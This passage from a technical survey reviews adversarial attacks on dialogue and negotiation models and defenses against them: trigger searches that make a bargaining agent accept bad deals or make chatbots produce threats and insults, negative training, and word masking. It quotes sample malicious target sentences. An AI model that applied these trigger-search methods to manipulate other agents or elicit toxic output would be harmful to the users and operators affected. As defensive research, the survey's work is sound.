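- The preemptive attack makes the target lower its demands in its next message, after which the adversary ends the conversation.
- The combined attack tries both at every turn and sends the ordinary message if neither works.

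For the reactive attack, let z(o) be the target's score for recording division o, o′ the division it would otherwise record, and F the set of divisions that give the adversary more points than the target. The search minimizes

max( z(o′) − max over o in F of z(o), −κ )

where κ sets how firmly the target must prefer the new division. It accepts only messages after which the marker that ends the conversation is the target's most likely next output. To choose a word to change, the search blanks out each word in turn and picks the one whose removal lowers this loss most. It then tries every word in the vocabulary in that place.

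In one game, the adversary wrote "i need the balls and fine book". The target ended the conversation and claimed nothing, so it scored 0 points to the adversary's 10.

### Alternating attack and retraining

To defend the agent, Cheng and colleagues trained it together with the black-box adversary. With S for a player's average score, the objective is

min over the target's parameters of [ max over the adversary's parameters of ( S_adversary − S_target ) ]

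This has the same nested form as ordinary adversarial training, with the score difference in place of the loss. In each round, the target learns from games against the current adversary, then the adversary learns to beat the updated target. This repeats until both stabilize. Cheng and colleagues alternated the training because training against one fixed attack tends to protect only against that attack.

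The table shows results over 2,000 random games. Scores are the opponent's against the target's.

| Opponent | Scores before retraining | Advantage | Scores after retraining | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 5.05 vs 5.00 | 0.05 | 6.51 vs 6.64 | −0.13 |
| Reused sentences | 5.65 vs 6.84 | −1.19 | 4.93 vs 7.59 | −2.66 |
| Learned adversary | 7.11 vs 4.79 | 2.32 | 5.71 vs 7.51 | −1.80 |
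| Preemptive attack | 6.78 vs 6.01 | 0.77 | 5.64 vs 7.41 | −1.77 |
| Reactive attack | 8.72 vs 3.77 | 4.95 | 8.83 vs 4.31 | 4.52 |
| Combined attack | 8.73 vs 2.95 | 5.78 | 8.05 vs 4.07 | 3.98 |

According to the paper's abstract, the attacks cut the agent's advantage from 2.68 to −5.76. But the 2.68 comes from games against the weaker imitating agent. Against an equal opponent, the agent was about even before the attacks.

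Retraining worked best against the kind of adversary used in training, whose advantage fell by 4.12 points. It also made the preemptive attack a losing one and did no harm to ordinary bargaining, where the share of games ending in agreement rose from 76% to 92%. But the reactive attack's advantage fell by only 0.43 points, and the combined attack still scored about twice as many points as the target. Someone with the agent's parameters could therefore still get very good deals. According to the paper, sentences that quickly end the conversation became much harder to find after retraining. The reactive attack depends on such sentences, but it still came out ahead in 81% of games, down from 90%.

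After retraining, the learned adversary reportedly still outscored the target in 63% of games, down from 69%, even though it averaged 1.80 points less. Since scores are whole numbers, it would have had to finish at least 6.5 points behind, on average, in the other games. That is possible, but one of the figures may be wrong.

### Whether the adversary was new

The white-box attacks search for messages during each game, using the parameters of the agent they are playing, so the messages were recomputed for the retrained agent. The paper doesn't make clear whether the learned adversary in the final test came from the alternating rounds or was newly trained against the finished agent.

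In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries to beat simulated robots at physical contests. After they retrained one robot against its adversary, that adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But new adversaries trained against the retrained robot won at least as often as the first one had. Cheng and colleagues used many rounds of training rather than one, which should help, but the advantage of −1.80 is good evidence of robustness only if the adversary was new.

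Later work on language models keeps the alternating scheme but aims for more varied attacks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains one model as both attacker and defender. This produced more diverse attacks than those from attackers trained alone, which settled into a few patterns. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger version that OpenAI used in training GPT-5.6, and write that robustness "remains far from solved".

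Tests of negotiation agents don't always include a trained adversary. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to buy goods and measured the share of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost that it kept when it made a deal. It kept 84% against a neutral seller, 70% against one that begged, 50% against one that insulted it and 13% against one that refused nearly every offer. The sellers were language models instructed to behave in these ways, and none had learned to exploit this buyer.

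### Steering a deal and dictating a sentence

The bargaining experiments measured how well an adversary can steer an outcome. The learned adversary's reward depends only on who gets which items, so it can succeed whether the target says "deal", "ok" or something else.

The reactive attack comes closer to controlling the agent's exact words, because it has to make the agent produce the marker that ends the conversation. But the agent routinely produces this marker in normal games, so forcing it is much easier than forcing an unusual sentence.

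An agent may resist one kind of control and not the other. The bargaining agent's training penalizes only a worse deal, so it does nothing to stop an adversary from making the agent insult a customer if the insult doesn't make the deal worse. Conversely, an agent that never writes a known malicious sentence can still accept a terrible offer. To stop an attacker from choosing what the agent says, training has to take the sentences themselves into account, as negative training does by making known malicious replies less likely.

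## Negative training against malicious dialogue responses

In *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, He and Glass (2018) searched for trigger inputs that make a dialogue model likely to write a particular threat or insult. They wrote 200 malicious sentences, such as "shut up", extended the list to 1,000 with variants such as "oh shut up", and looked for a trigger for each one. Unlike the keyword attack in *Seq2Sick*, their attack targets whole sentences, because a word such as "kill" is often harmless in technical advice. It also has no perturbation budget, because a support assistant should not threaten its user whatever the user types.

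He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, trained the model to make malicious sentences less likely after the triggers. They then repeated the search for triggers on the defended model, which few evaluations of the period did.

### The search for triggers

The models were recurrent networks that read only the previous remark, up to 15 words. He and Glass trained them on Ubuntu support chats, Switchboard telephone calls and film subtitles from OpenSubtitles. The chats and calls are mostly friendly, while the subtitles contain many threats and insults.

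For a target sentence y of m words, counting the marker that ends it, the search looks for an input x that minimizes

L(x; y) = −(1/m) Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x) + λ R(x)

The first term is the model's average loss on the target's words. R(x) is the trigger's average per-word loss under a language model trained on the same conversations. Setting λ to 1 favors inputs that a real user might type, and setting it to 0 allows gibberish.

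1. Start from random words, or from a sentence sampled from the language model if the trigger has to be plausible.
2. At the first position, use the gradient to list the 100 most promising words.
3. Run the model with each of the 100 in that position, and keep the one that lowers L most. If none lowers it, keep the present word.
4. Do the same at every other position, then begin a new sweep. Stop when a sweep brings no improvement, or after 50 sweeps.
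5. Repeat from ten random starting points and return the best input.

He and Glass first tried moving the input vectors freely along the gradient. This made the model write 7.2% of the malicious sentences in one version and 1.7% in another. When they converted the second version's inputs to real words, none of them worked. The final search therefore uses real words throughout.

They also checked how often the search misses an existing trigger by searching for inputs that would produce each of 500 replies the Ubuntu models had generated under greedy decoding. The search succeeded for 65% of the replies with one model design and 82.8% with another, so a failed search is weak evidence that no greedy trigger exists. On the other two collections, where the check required only that a reply be likely, the search succeeded at least 99.4% of the time.

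### Three kinds of hit

A greedy hit means that the model writes exactly the target sentence under greedy decoding. For sampling, He and Glass instead compare the target's word probabilities with a threshold, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the words of human replies in the test data. The threshold was 1.7% for the Ubuntu model in the negative training experiments.

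A target sentence is an average hit if the geometric mean of its word probabilities is above the threshold, and a minimum hit if every word's probability is above it. The minimum hit is stricter because common words can raise the average of a sentence whose one malicious word is very unlikely. The invented probabilities below show the difference for the target "i hate you".

| | i | hate | you | (end) | Geometric mean | Whole sentence | Hit |
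|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger A | 20% | 0.4% | 60% | 50% | 12% | 1 in 4,200 | average |
| Trigger B | 20% | 3% | 60% | 50% | 21% | 1 in 560 | average and minimum |

Each rule also has a version that accepts only plausible triggers. Under the language model, the trigger's words must be at least as likely, on average, as those of real replies.

Neither rule requires the model to have generated the sentence. If all four tokens of "i hate you" were exactly at the Ubuntu threshold, the model would generate it about once in 12.5 million samples. The human replies in the test data are typically just as improbable, because there are so many ways to answer a remark. The threshold therefore identifies malicious sentences to which the model assigns no less probability than it does to proper ones, but it does not measure how often a user would see them.

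### Greedy decoding and sampling

The table gives the percentage of malicious sentences hit in the 2018 experiments, for models with attention.

| Training data | Greedy | Minimum | Average | Minimum, plausible trigger | Average, plausible trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 0 | 16.7 | 57.7 | 10.2 | 49.2 |
| Switchboard | 0 | 0.1 | 20.8 | 0 | 19.6 |
| OpenSubtitles | 6.6 | 29.4 | 73.5 | 9.8 | 60.8 |

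He and Glass later summarized the rate under sampling as around 10%. This fits the minimum-hit rates for plausible triggers on Ubuntu and OpenSubtitles, but the other rates range from 0% to almost 75%.

Greedy decoding resisted the attack almost completely. It produces a malicious sentence only if every word is the model's first choice, and the model usually ranks the words of dull replies first. Sampling can still pick a malicious word that ranks lower. In a toy task with short character strings, He and Glass tried all 1.3 billion possible inputs, and greedy decoding produced none of 500 malicious strings.

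This safety comes with less varied replies. On Switchboard, a single reply made up 37.4% of the later model's output under greedy decoding. Developers who want more varied conversation use sampling, which can produce unlikely sentences. Greedy decoding is also safe only if the training data are benign. The OpenSubtitles model could be made to produce "i 'll kill you" and "go to hell", although the triggers were strings of unconnected words.

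Plausible triggers were often somewhat related to the reply. A question about changing a password made "what is your password" likely. "I will kill you" became likely after "do n't know how to kill, but you might be using it". Ubuntu users often talk about killing processes, and joke that someone's mother might kill them for wiping a computer. The model combined such phrases into a threat without learning that the threat needs a joking context. More than 70% of the Ubuntu sentences with plausible minimum hits never occur in the training data, even as part of a longer sentence, so deleting offensive lines would not have removed them. He and Glass concluded that ordinary training teaches a model what to say but not "what not to say".

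The attacker still could not force arbitrary outputs. The search found no hits of any kind for 500 random strings of common words. It is harder to make the decoder produce ungrammatical sentences than fluent threats.

### Lowering the probability of a bad reply

Negative training starts from the chance that the model gives a bad reply. Let c(x, y) be 1 if reply y to input x is bad and 0 otherwise. The objective is to minimize

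L_neg = average over inputs x of Σ_y P(y | x) c(x, y)

Because the gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P, the gradient of this loss is

∇L_neg = average over inputs x, and over replies y drawn from the model, of c(x, y) ∇ log P(y | x)

A step against this gradient lowers the log probability of every sampled bad reply, whereas ordinary training raises the log probability of human replies.

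Sampling replies would almost never produce the listed sentences, however. The practical algorithm of He and Glass therefore supplies them directly.

1. Take a malicious sentence from the training list and search for a trigger.
2. If the result is a hit, move the parameters θ to make the sentence less likely: θ ← θ − α ∇ log P(target | trigger).
3. Take a real conversation from the training data and move the parameters to make its human reply more likely, with weight λ_pos.
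4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the trigger no longer gives a hit, then go on to the next sentence.
5. After the whole list, start again with new searches, for 20 rounds in all.

This departs from the objective, which weights each bad reply by its probability. A reply with a probability of one in a million would barely affect the true gradient, but the algorithm gives it full weight if it counts as a hit. That makes sense against an attacker, who looks for rare inputs that would have little effect on an average over ordinary conversations.

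Step 3 keeps the model able to talk. He and Glass set λ_pos to 0.1 for Ubuntu and 1 for the other two collections.

Adversarial training would pair each trigger with a correct reply. In dialogue there is often no such reply, especially when the trigger is gibberish, and making one good answer more likely does not necessarily prevent a particular insult. Negative training directly lowers the probability of the insult, but it does not determine what the model will say instead. The margin loss of Niu and Bansal has the same limitation.

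### Sparing frequent words

At first, negative training damaged ordinary conversation, and the damage was worst when λ_pos was small. The target "i hate you" contains one hostile word, two very common words and the end marker. If training penalizes all four, and hundreds of other targets also contain "you" and the end marker, the penalties on these common tokens add up, and the model gives them too little probability in normal replies.

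He and Glass solved this by applying no negative gradient to the end marker or to the words "you", "i", "me", "are", "to" and "do". In "i hate you", only "hate" receives a penalty. This is a crude way to find the harmful part of a sentence. In a plot of some OpenSubtitles results, almost every word of the malicious sentences became less likely, although the spared words helped. For a target such as "i shall take my revenge", He and Glass would have preferred to penalize only "take my revenge".

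### Hit rates after training

The training list had 500 sentences, and the test list had another 500. He and Glass also trained a paraphrase model and used it to enlarge the training list to 1,000 or 2,500 sentences. They used the same lists for all three collections, and no test sentence appeared in a training list.

The table gives the percentage of sentences hit. It uses minimum hits for Ubuntu and OpenSubtitles and average hits for Switchboard, where minimum hits were very rare. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts human replies, so lower is better. A perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words at each step.

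| Data and training | Any trigger: training list | Any trigger: test list | Perplexity | Plausible trigger: training list | Plausible trigger: test list | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu, undefended | 16.4 | 12.6 | 59.49 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 59.49 |
| 500 targets | 0 | 2.0 | 60.42 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 59.97 |
| 1,000 targets | 0.1 | 1.4 | 60.72 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 60.21 |
| 2,500 targets | 0.04 | 0 | 62.11 | 0.2 | 0 | 63.37 |
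| Switchboard, undefended | 27.8 | 27.6 | 42.81 | 19.6 | 21.0 | 42.81 |
| 500 targets | 3.8 | 13.4 | 42.91 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 42.70 |
| 1,000 targets | 2.4 | 5.0 | 42.96 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 42.76 |
| 2,500 targets | 1.3 | 2.6 | 43.51 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 43.24 |
| OpenSubtitles, undefended | 40.7 | 36.6 | 70.81 | 19.2 | 13.6 | 70.81 |
| 500 targets | 5.8 | 12.2 | 77.90 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 73.48 |
| 1,000 targets | 5.2 | 7.0 | 68.77 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 68.92 |
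| 2,500 targets | 4.8 | 6.0 | 74.07 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 75.90 |

The paper's text does not match its table in two places. The text gives 12.6% as the Ubuntu rate after negative training, but in the table that is the undefended rate on the test list, and the rate after training on 500 targets is 2.0%. The text also puts the rate on the training list below 5% for every collection, but the table gives 5.8% for OpenSubtitles.

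Training against the original list removed 84% of the hits on held-out sentences for Ubuntu, 51% for Switchboard and 67% for OpenSubtitles. Training against 2,500 targets removed 100%, 91% and 84%. Each addition of paraphrases lowered the hit rate on test sentences for both kinds of trigger. None of the 500 Ubuntu sentences produced a hit, but the true rate for similar sentences could still be as high as about 0.6%.

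### Effects on ordinary replies

With the longest target list and unrestricted triggers, perplexity rose by 4.4% on Ubuntu and 1.6% on Switchboard. On OpenSubtitles it rose by 10% with 500 targets but fell below the undefended level with 1,000. He and Glass describe the change as little or none, which is fair for Ubuntu and Switchboard but generous for OpenSubtitles.

Ordinary replies also stayed much the same. When beam search listed the ten most likely replies to an input, the lists before and after training overlapped by more than 90%.

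The only human ratings come from a separate experiment, in which He and Glass used negative training against dull replies by penalizing any reply that the model gave too often. On Switchboard, this cut the share of the most frequent reply from 37.4% to 9.8%. Four raters then compared 300 pairs of replies for each collection, with these results in percent.

| Data | Preferred the retrained model | Preferred the original | Tie |
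|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 21.3 | 14.0 | 64.6 |
| Switchboard | 36.4 | 18.3 | 45.1 |
| OpenSubtitles | 22.6 | 19.0 | 58.3 |

The paper reports a significant win on all three collections, but the OpenSubtitles lead is only about 11 pairs out of 300, which chance could easily produce. These ratings don't show that training against malicious sentences preserves quality, because the raters judged a model trained for a different purpose. The retrained model might also be easier to trigger, because its greedy replies are more varied, and dull replies had kept greedy decoding from producing malicious ones. He and Glass report no malicious hit rates for this model.

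### The strength of the test

The attack was adaptive, since the search used the defended model's own parameters and gradients to find new triggers. The drop in hits therefore can't come from reusing old triggers that no longer fit the model, a problem Si and colleagues demonstrated for text classifiers. Negative training also changes only the model's parameters, so it adds no separate component that would stop the search from computing gradients. For a defense against chosen sentences, the drop in hits is much better evidence than a BLEU score on noisy text.

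But the test used the same search method as the training, and ran a smaller search than in 2018, with at most five sweeps instead of fifty and five starting points instead of ten. He and Glass say that larger settings find slightly more hits. They did not try a different kind of search or triggers spread over several conversation turns. An attacker with more time might find triggers that this search misses on both the old and the new model.

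The test sentences were also close relatives of the training sentences.

| Training list | Paraphrase | Test list |
|---|---|---|
| i will kill you | i 'll kill myself | i 'm going to kill |
| you are stupid | you 're stupid | you are so stupid |
| you shut up | shut your mouth | can you shut up |
| you are broken | you 're broken | are you broken |

Because the algorithm avoids penalizing common words, it mostly penalizes words such as "kill" and "stupid", which also appear in the test sentences. The low test rates are good evidence that the defense works against rewordings of known insults, but little evidence that it works against other kinds of harmful replies, such as a request for the user's password, if the training list contains nothing similar.

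A more basic problem is that training stops at the same threshold that the evaluation uses. With trigger B, the model gives "hate" a probability of 3% and "i hate you" a probability of 1 in 560. If negative training lowers "hate" to just under 1.7% and leaves the other words' probabilities unchanged, the minimum hit disappears, but the model will still write the sentence about once in 1,000 samples. Measured by hit rate, this would be a complete success, although the attacker's chance of getting the sentence has fallen by less than half.

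The 2018 experiments included a check that could have revealed such near misses. When He and Glass halved the threshold for the undefended Ubuntu model, minimum hits rose from 16.7% to 23.9%, and average hits from 57.7% to 79.2%. They report no such check for the defended models. The OpenSubtitles plot shows lower probabilities for the malicious words, so the drop was more than marginal for at least some sentences, but the plot covers only a few examples.

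He and Glass could have measured the attack success rate directly by sampling several thousand replies to each trigger, before and after training, and counting how many contained the target or any other insult or threat. Counting the other replies matters because a trigger for "i will kill you" probably also makes "i 'll kill you" and many other threats more likely. These threats may be common together even if each one is rare, and a model could move probability from a threat on the target list to one that isn't on it. Without these counts, we don't know how often a user who enters a trigger would receive a malicious reply.

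The fall in hit rates means an attacker can elicit fewer of the target sentences, which matters more to one who wants a particular sentence than to one who would accept any insult. On Switchboard, 67 of the 500 test sentences were still hits after training on the original list, and 13 after training on the longest one.

### Where the removed probability goes

*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) describes negative training as close to its own method, unlikelihood training. Unlikelihood training penalizes an unwanted word with the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the word's probability, while negative training in effect uses log p. The two losses differ in how strongly they lower the score from which the model computes p. The size of the gradient with respect to that score is 1 − p for negative training and p for unlikelihood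 training. The gradients are equal when the word's probability is 50%, but at 2% they are 0.98 for negative training and 0.02 for unlikelihood training.

Negative training keeps pushing a word's probability down at almost full strength however unlikely the word has become, and it stops only when a trigger no longer produces a hit. Pushing this hard is useful for words that are already unlikely, as most words in the malicious sentences are, but it can distort the model if it continues too long.

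Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) measured this distortion in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*. They point out that neither loss specifies which words should receive the probability taken from the unwanted one. Their alternative sets the unwanted word's probability to zero and scales up the others in proportion. If three words have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and the third is toxic, the new targets are 62.5%, 37.5% and 0%.

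They tried all three methods on a model that writes replies to online comments. BLEU here compares the new replies with the model's earlier ones, so a high score means little else changed. The last two columns count obvious faults.

| Training | Toxic replies (%) | BLEU against earlier replies | Repeated words | Stray "??" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.2 | 100 | 16 | 4 |
| Negative likelihood | 1.8 | 13.6 | 287 | 136 |
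| Unlikelihood | 1.7 | 37.1 | 23 | 1,122 |
| Targeted negative training | 1.9 | 61.1 | 33 | 3 |

All three methods removed about the same amount of toxic text, but negative likelihood changed the other replies most. Zhang and colleagues applied the penalty to toxic words in the model's own replies and left out He and Glass's stopping rule. He and Glass's model kept most of its beam search results, so the damage in the table is probably larger than the original method would cause. The experiment used greedy decoding and had no attacker, so it compares side effects rather than resistance to triggers.

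*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) suggests another source of bad replies to train against. One language model wrote questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot, and a classifier identified offensive answers among the chatbot's own replies. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. Training the question writer with reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%, though 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

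This approach needs no list of target sentences, and it counts replies instead of measuring probabilities. Perez and colleagues propose lowering the probability of the offensive replies they found, and cite He and Glass for the method. They did not do that training, so their results don't show how many of the questions would still have drawn offensive replies afterward.

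## Masking trigger words in chatbot conversations

An attacker who wants to embarrass a chatbot's owner may not care which insult the chatbot writes. Negative training works from a list of sentences, so it can miss insults missing from the list. Other attacks and defenses use a classifier to recognize toxic language in general.

### From odd strings to natural sentences

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for universal triggers, short strings that push a model toward a chosen kind of output whatever text they accompany. Their trigger for the language model GPT-2 was a nonsensical string of six word pieces. Of 100 texts that GPT-2 wrote after it, 63 contained an explicitly racist statement. The same trigger worked about as well (58%) on a version of GPT-2 three times the size. The attack targeted a kind of content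 rather than a particular sentence because a good language model continues the user's text grammatically, so no fixed string can force the same sentence after every input.

Such strings are easy to stop with a filter that rejects high-perplexity messages. In *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* (2022), Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues measured the strings' perplexity under GPT-2 at about 10 million, compared with 39 for ordinary chatbot conversation. *LightDefense* (2025) still uses a perplexity filter as a baseline. The strings are also useless against a voice assistant, because its speech recognizer is designed for normal language.

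Mehrabi and colleagues therefore wanted triggers that would get past a filter. The attacker's message had to be fluent, fit the conversation so far and provoke a toxic reply from the chatbot. Their strongest natural attack had an average perplexity of about 160. Human raters found its messages more fluent and relevant than the nonsense strings, and judged about 20% of the chatbot's replies toxic, a rate similar to the other attacks.

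These messages sounded natural, but most were not polite. The table shows three versions of the attack, with average toxicity scores from Perspective API, a public classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1.

| Attacker's message | Toxicity of message | Toxicity of reply | Most toxic reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| As toxic as possible | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| Mildly toxic | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| As harmless as possible | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.64 |

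The attack worked best when the attacker was rude first, so a toxicity filter on the user's messages would probably catch much of it.

Inoffensive prompts can also trigger unsafe replies. Yu and Sagae (2021), in *Automatically Exposing Problems with Neural Dialog Models*, attacked the chatbot BlenderBot with a search that penalized offensive prompts. According to human raters, the share of unsafe replies rose from 9.2% to 26.3%, while the share of unsafe prompts barely changed (16.5% to 17.1%). A filter on the user's messages would do little against this attack, and Mehrabi and colleagues did not test their defense on it.

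### Finding the word to mask

The defense of Mehrabi and colleagues edits the input, as the cleaners for misspelled source text do, but only after the chatbot has drafted a toxic reply.

1. Draft a reply and run a toxicity classifier, Toxic-bert, on it. If the reply passes, send it.
2. If it fails, find the word in the reply that contributed most to the classifier's verdict.
3. Find the word in the user's latest message that contributed most to the chatbot's choice of that word.
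4. Mask that word in the message and generate a new reply.
5. Run the classifier again. If the new reply is still toxic, repeat the process and mask more words.

Step 3 uses a method called LERG, from Tuan, Pryor and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation*. It removes parts of the message and measures how the probability of each reply word changes. In one of its two versions, the influence of message word xᵢ on reply word yⱼ is

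Φ(i, j) = average over x̃ of [ log P(yⱼ | x̃ and xᵢ, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) − log P(yⱼ | x̃, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) ]

where x̃ is a random selection of the other message words. Averaging over many selections matters because a word's effect may depend on which other words are present.

Suppose a user writes "my brother sings awful songs" and the chatbot drafts "he sounds like an idiot". Toxic-bert flags the draft, and step 2 identifies "idiot" as the main reason. The table uses invented numbers to compare the influence of two message words on "idiot", with two selections for each word.

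| Message word | Other words kept | P("idiot") with the word | P("idiot") without it | Difference in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | my brother sings songs | 0.12 | 0.01 | 2.48 |
| awful | brother songs | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.79 |
| brother | my sings awful songs | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| brother | awful songs | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

"Awful" has an average influence of 2.14, and "brother" has 0.29. If the other words also score low, the defense masks "awful", and the chatbot receives "my brother sings [masked] songs". The chatbot might now answer "what kind of songs does he sing?", which passes the classifier.

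The new reply stays on the subject because most of the message is still there. But the masked message no longer includes the user's opinion of the songs, so the chatbot could just as well have answered "I love his songs". Something similar happens in the paper's opening example. When a user says "I hate animals", the undefended chatbot agrees and says it wants to kill them, while the defended chatbot says it loves animals and enjoys feeding them. The defended reply is harmless, but masking can also remove the word that matters most to the user.

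### Results under three classifiers

Mehrabi and colleagues had the chatbot model DialoGPT generate both sides of 100 ten-turn conversations. Half began with a sentence on a neutral topic and half with a sentence from Reddit on a more sensitive topic. The attack came on the third turn. They measured the defense by the percentage drop in toxic replies, using three classifiers. Toxic-bert was the least sensitive, Perspective API matched human judgment best, and the third was a more sensitive safety classifier from Facebook AI Research.

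The defense removed 100% of the toxic replies, as measured by Toxic-bert. Masking one word was enough for every attack except a somewhat more fluent version of the universal trigger. For that version, masking one word was enough in almost 90% of cases, and the rest required masking up to three.

The 100% is less impressive than it looks, because the defense keeps masking words until Toxic-bert no longer flags the reply. The more important finding is how few words it has to mask. If people judged about 20 replies in 100 toxic, Toxic-bert probably flagged no more than that for most attacks, so the 100% also rests on few cases.

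The other two classifiers provide a fairer test because the defense does not use them. Both detected fewer toxic replies after masking, but in the paper's chart no attack's success falls by much more than 70%. The same gap appeared in a larger experiment, in which Mehrabi and colleagues applied one round of masking after giving GPT-2 100,000 text openings from a public collection that often leads models to produce toxic language.

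| Classifier | Drop in toxic GPT-2 outputs (%) |
|---|---|
| Toxic-bert (used by the defense) | 81 |
| Perspective API | 31 |
| Safety classifier | 23 |

Nobody had designed these openings to attack GPT-2, and further rounds would presumably have helped. Still, most of the outputs that Perspective API classified as toxic remained. Toxic-bert probably hadn't flagged some of them at the start, in which case the defense never acted on them.

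The researchers themselves also tried to provoke toxic replies from DialoGPT. They succeeded in 10% of attempts, and one round of masking cut these replies by 70%.

Steps 2 and 3 get some support from a comparison with a defender who knows the attack and masks the exact words that its search chose as triggers. This masking removed 75% of toxic replies for the most toxic natural attack, 50% for the mildly toxic one and none for the harmless one. Tracing the toxic word back through the conversation works better because the rest of the attacker's message can also trigger toxic replies. The round figures of 50% and 0% suggest that there were very few toxic replies to remove.

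### Changing the subject

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju et al., 2020) describes the main rival defense, in which a classifier checks both the user's message and the chatbot's draft. If it flags either one, the chatbot asks "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" and proposes a random topic from a list of 1,087 safe ones. Since the replacement is harmless, the defense fails mainly when the classifier misses unsafe text.

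Xu and colleagues had people try to goad chatbots into saying something unsafe. They trained a new classifier on the resulting conversations and kept 180 others for testing. Three human judges rated each reply. The table's last column shows how often people preferred a long conversation with the defended BlenderBot to one with the original, so 50% would be a tie.

| Defense | Acceptable replies under attack (%) | Subject changes in ordinary chat (%) | Preferred to the original (%) |
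|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | – | – |
| Ordinary safety classifier | 87.2 | 2.6 | 45 |
| Classifier trained on hostile chats | 94.4 | 0.3 | 47 |
| The same, also avoiding sensitive topics | 96.6 | 4.8 | 51 |
| No classifier, but trained to change the subject | 75.6 | 0.0 | 46 |

The classifier trained on hostile chats reduced unacceptable replies from 45.0% to 5.6%. This is stronger evidence than a toxicity score because people judged the replies. Xu and colleagues warned against evaluating such a system with its own classifier, since "it will appear to be perfect". The same objection applies to the 100% that Mehrabi and colleagues report for their defense and this one.

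None of the differences in preference is statistically significant, so Xu and colleagues conclude that their defense hardly affects the quality of conversation. Mehrabi and colleagues concluded the opposite. They asked three people to rate each of 27 conversations per defense on a scale from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). The masking defense scored highest for both fluency and relevance. Its relevance ratings were mostly moderate to good, while those for the topic changes were poor.

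Both conclusions can be true, because Xu and colleagues studied ordinary chats, while Mehrabi and colleagues studied conversations under attack. In ordinary chats, Xu and colleagues' best classifier triggered a change of subject in only 0.3% of replies, so for most users the abrupt change is a rare annoyance. It matters more when a user describes a painful or offensive experience, because a classifier may flag the user's own words and the chatbot then suggests an unrelated topic, such as paddleboarding.

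The sample of 27 conversations is also too small to show that masking is as safe as changing the subject. A defense that let a toxic reply through in one of every twenty conversations would have about a 25% chance of letting none through in 27.

### An attacker who knows the defense

Mehrabi and colleagues tested the defense against an attacker who selects messages with a different toxicity classifier from the defender's. The reduction measured by Toxic-bert was still 100%, which shows that the defense does not depend on both sides using the same classifier. However, this was not an adaptive attack, as the paper reports no search for messages that defeat the masking itself.

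People who can keep talking to a chatbot learn its weaknesses. Xu and colleagues' hired attackers got more unsafe replies later in a conversation, and also as they completed more conversations. But the 180 test conversations were fixed in advance and came from attacks on several chatbots, so this test also leaves out attackers who adapt to the defended chatbot.

An adaptive attacker could look for replies that people find offensive but Toxic-bert does not flag. These replies may contain no offensive words. When Xu and colleagues stopped BlenderBot from using words on a banned list, the share of its replies that a classifier flagged fell only from 10.0% to 9.1%, or to 7.9% with another list. Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when no single word makes a sentence toxic. A better classifier would help. In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh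 and colleagues (2023) report that adversarial training can make a classifier more robust, even to attacks it has not trained on.

The attacker could also spread the provocation over many words or several turns, since the defense masks only words in the latest message. The attack in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) hides text in a document so that a search system retrieves the document. Masking ten random tokens left the attack's success rate at 100%. Masking exactly the attacker's tokens reduced the success rate substantially, but many of them were common words that a defender could hardly tell from the rest.

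Removing part of a trigger usually weakens it. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) found that GPT-2 wrote fewer racist sentences as more words were removed from the trigger, although with only ten samples per version. But when Wallace and colleagues shortened a trigger they had built for one question-answering model and tried it on another, its success rate rose from 49.7% to 72.9%. Masking the wrong word could therefore strengthen an attack, which is why the final check in the defense matters.

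*Dagger Behind Smile* (2025) describes a later method, Token Highlighter, which works without first needing a toxic draft. It uses gradients to find the prompt words that most affect the probability of a compliant opening, "Sure, I'd like to help you with this", and scales down their embeddings instead of masking them. This suits attacks that try to make a language model comply with a harmful request, but a toxic reply doesn't have to begin with an offer of help.

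### How much control the masking removes

The DialoGPT experiments count replies that the chatbot actually wrote, so their results are easier to interpret than the hit rates for negative training. Before the defense, a natural trigger produced a toxic reply about one time in five. A 70% reduction would lower this to 6%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who sent ten such triggers would still have a 46% chance of getting at least one toxic reply. This estimate combines human ratings of the attack with the approximate best results under other classifiers, so the true rate for some attacks may be higher.

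An attacker who wants one particular insult would presumably succeed less often, because the defense blocks many of the replies that could contain it. The defense would not stop someone who wants a polite falsehood, such as a promise that a product is free, because toxic-bert would accept the draft and the masking would never begin. Covering such a case would take a classifier that recognizes false promises, and the defense would work only as well as that classifier does.

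## Whether resistance to noise limits a targeted attacker

Researchers tested most translation defenses on noise or untargeted attacks. A reader may infer from a good score on such a test that the defense also limits an attacker who wants a particular word in the output. This inference has four steps.

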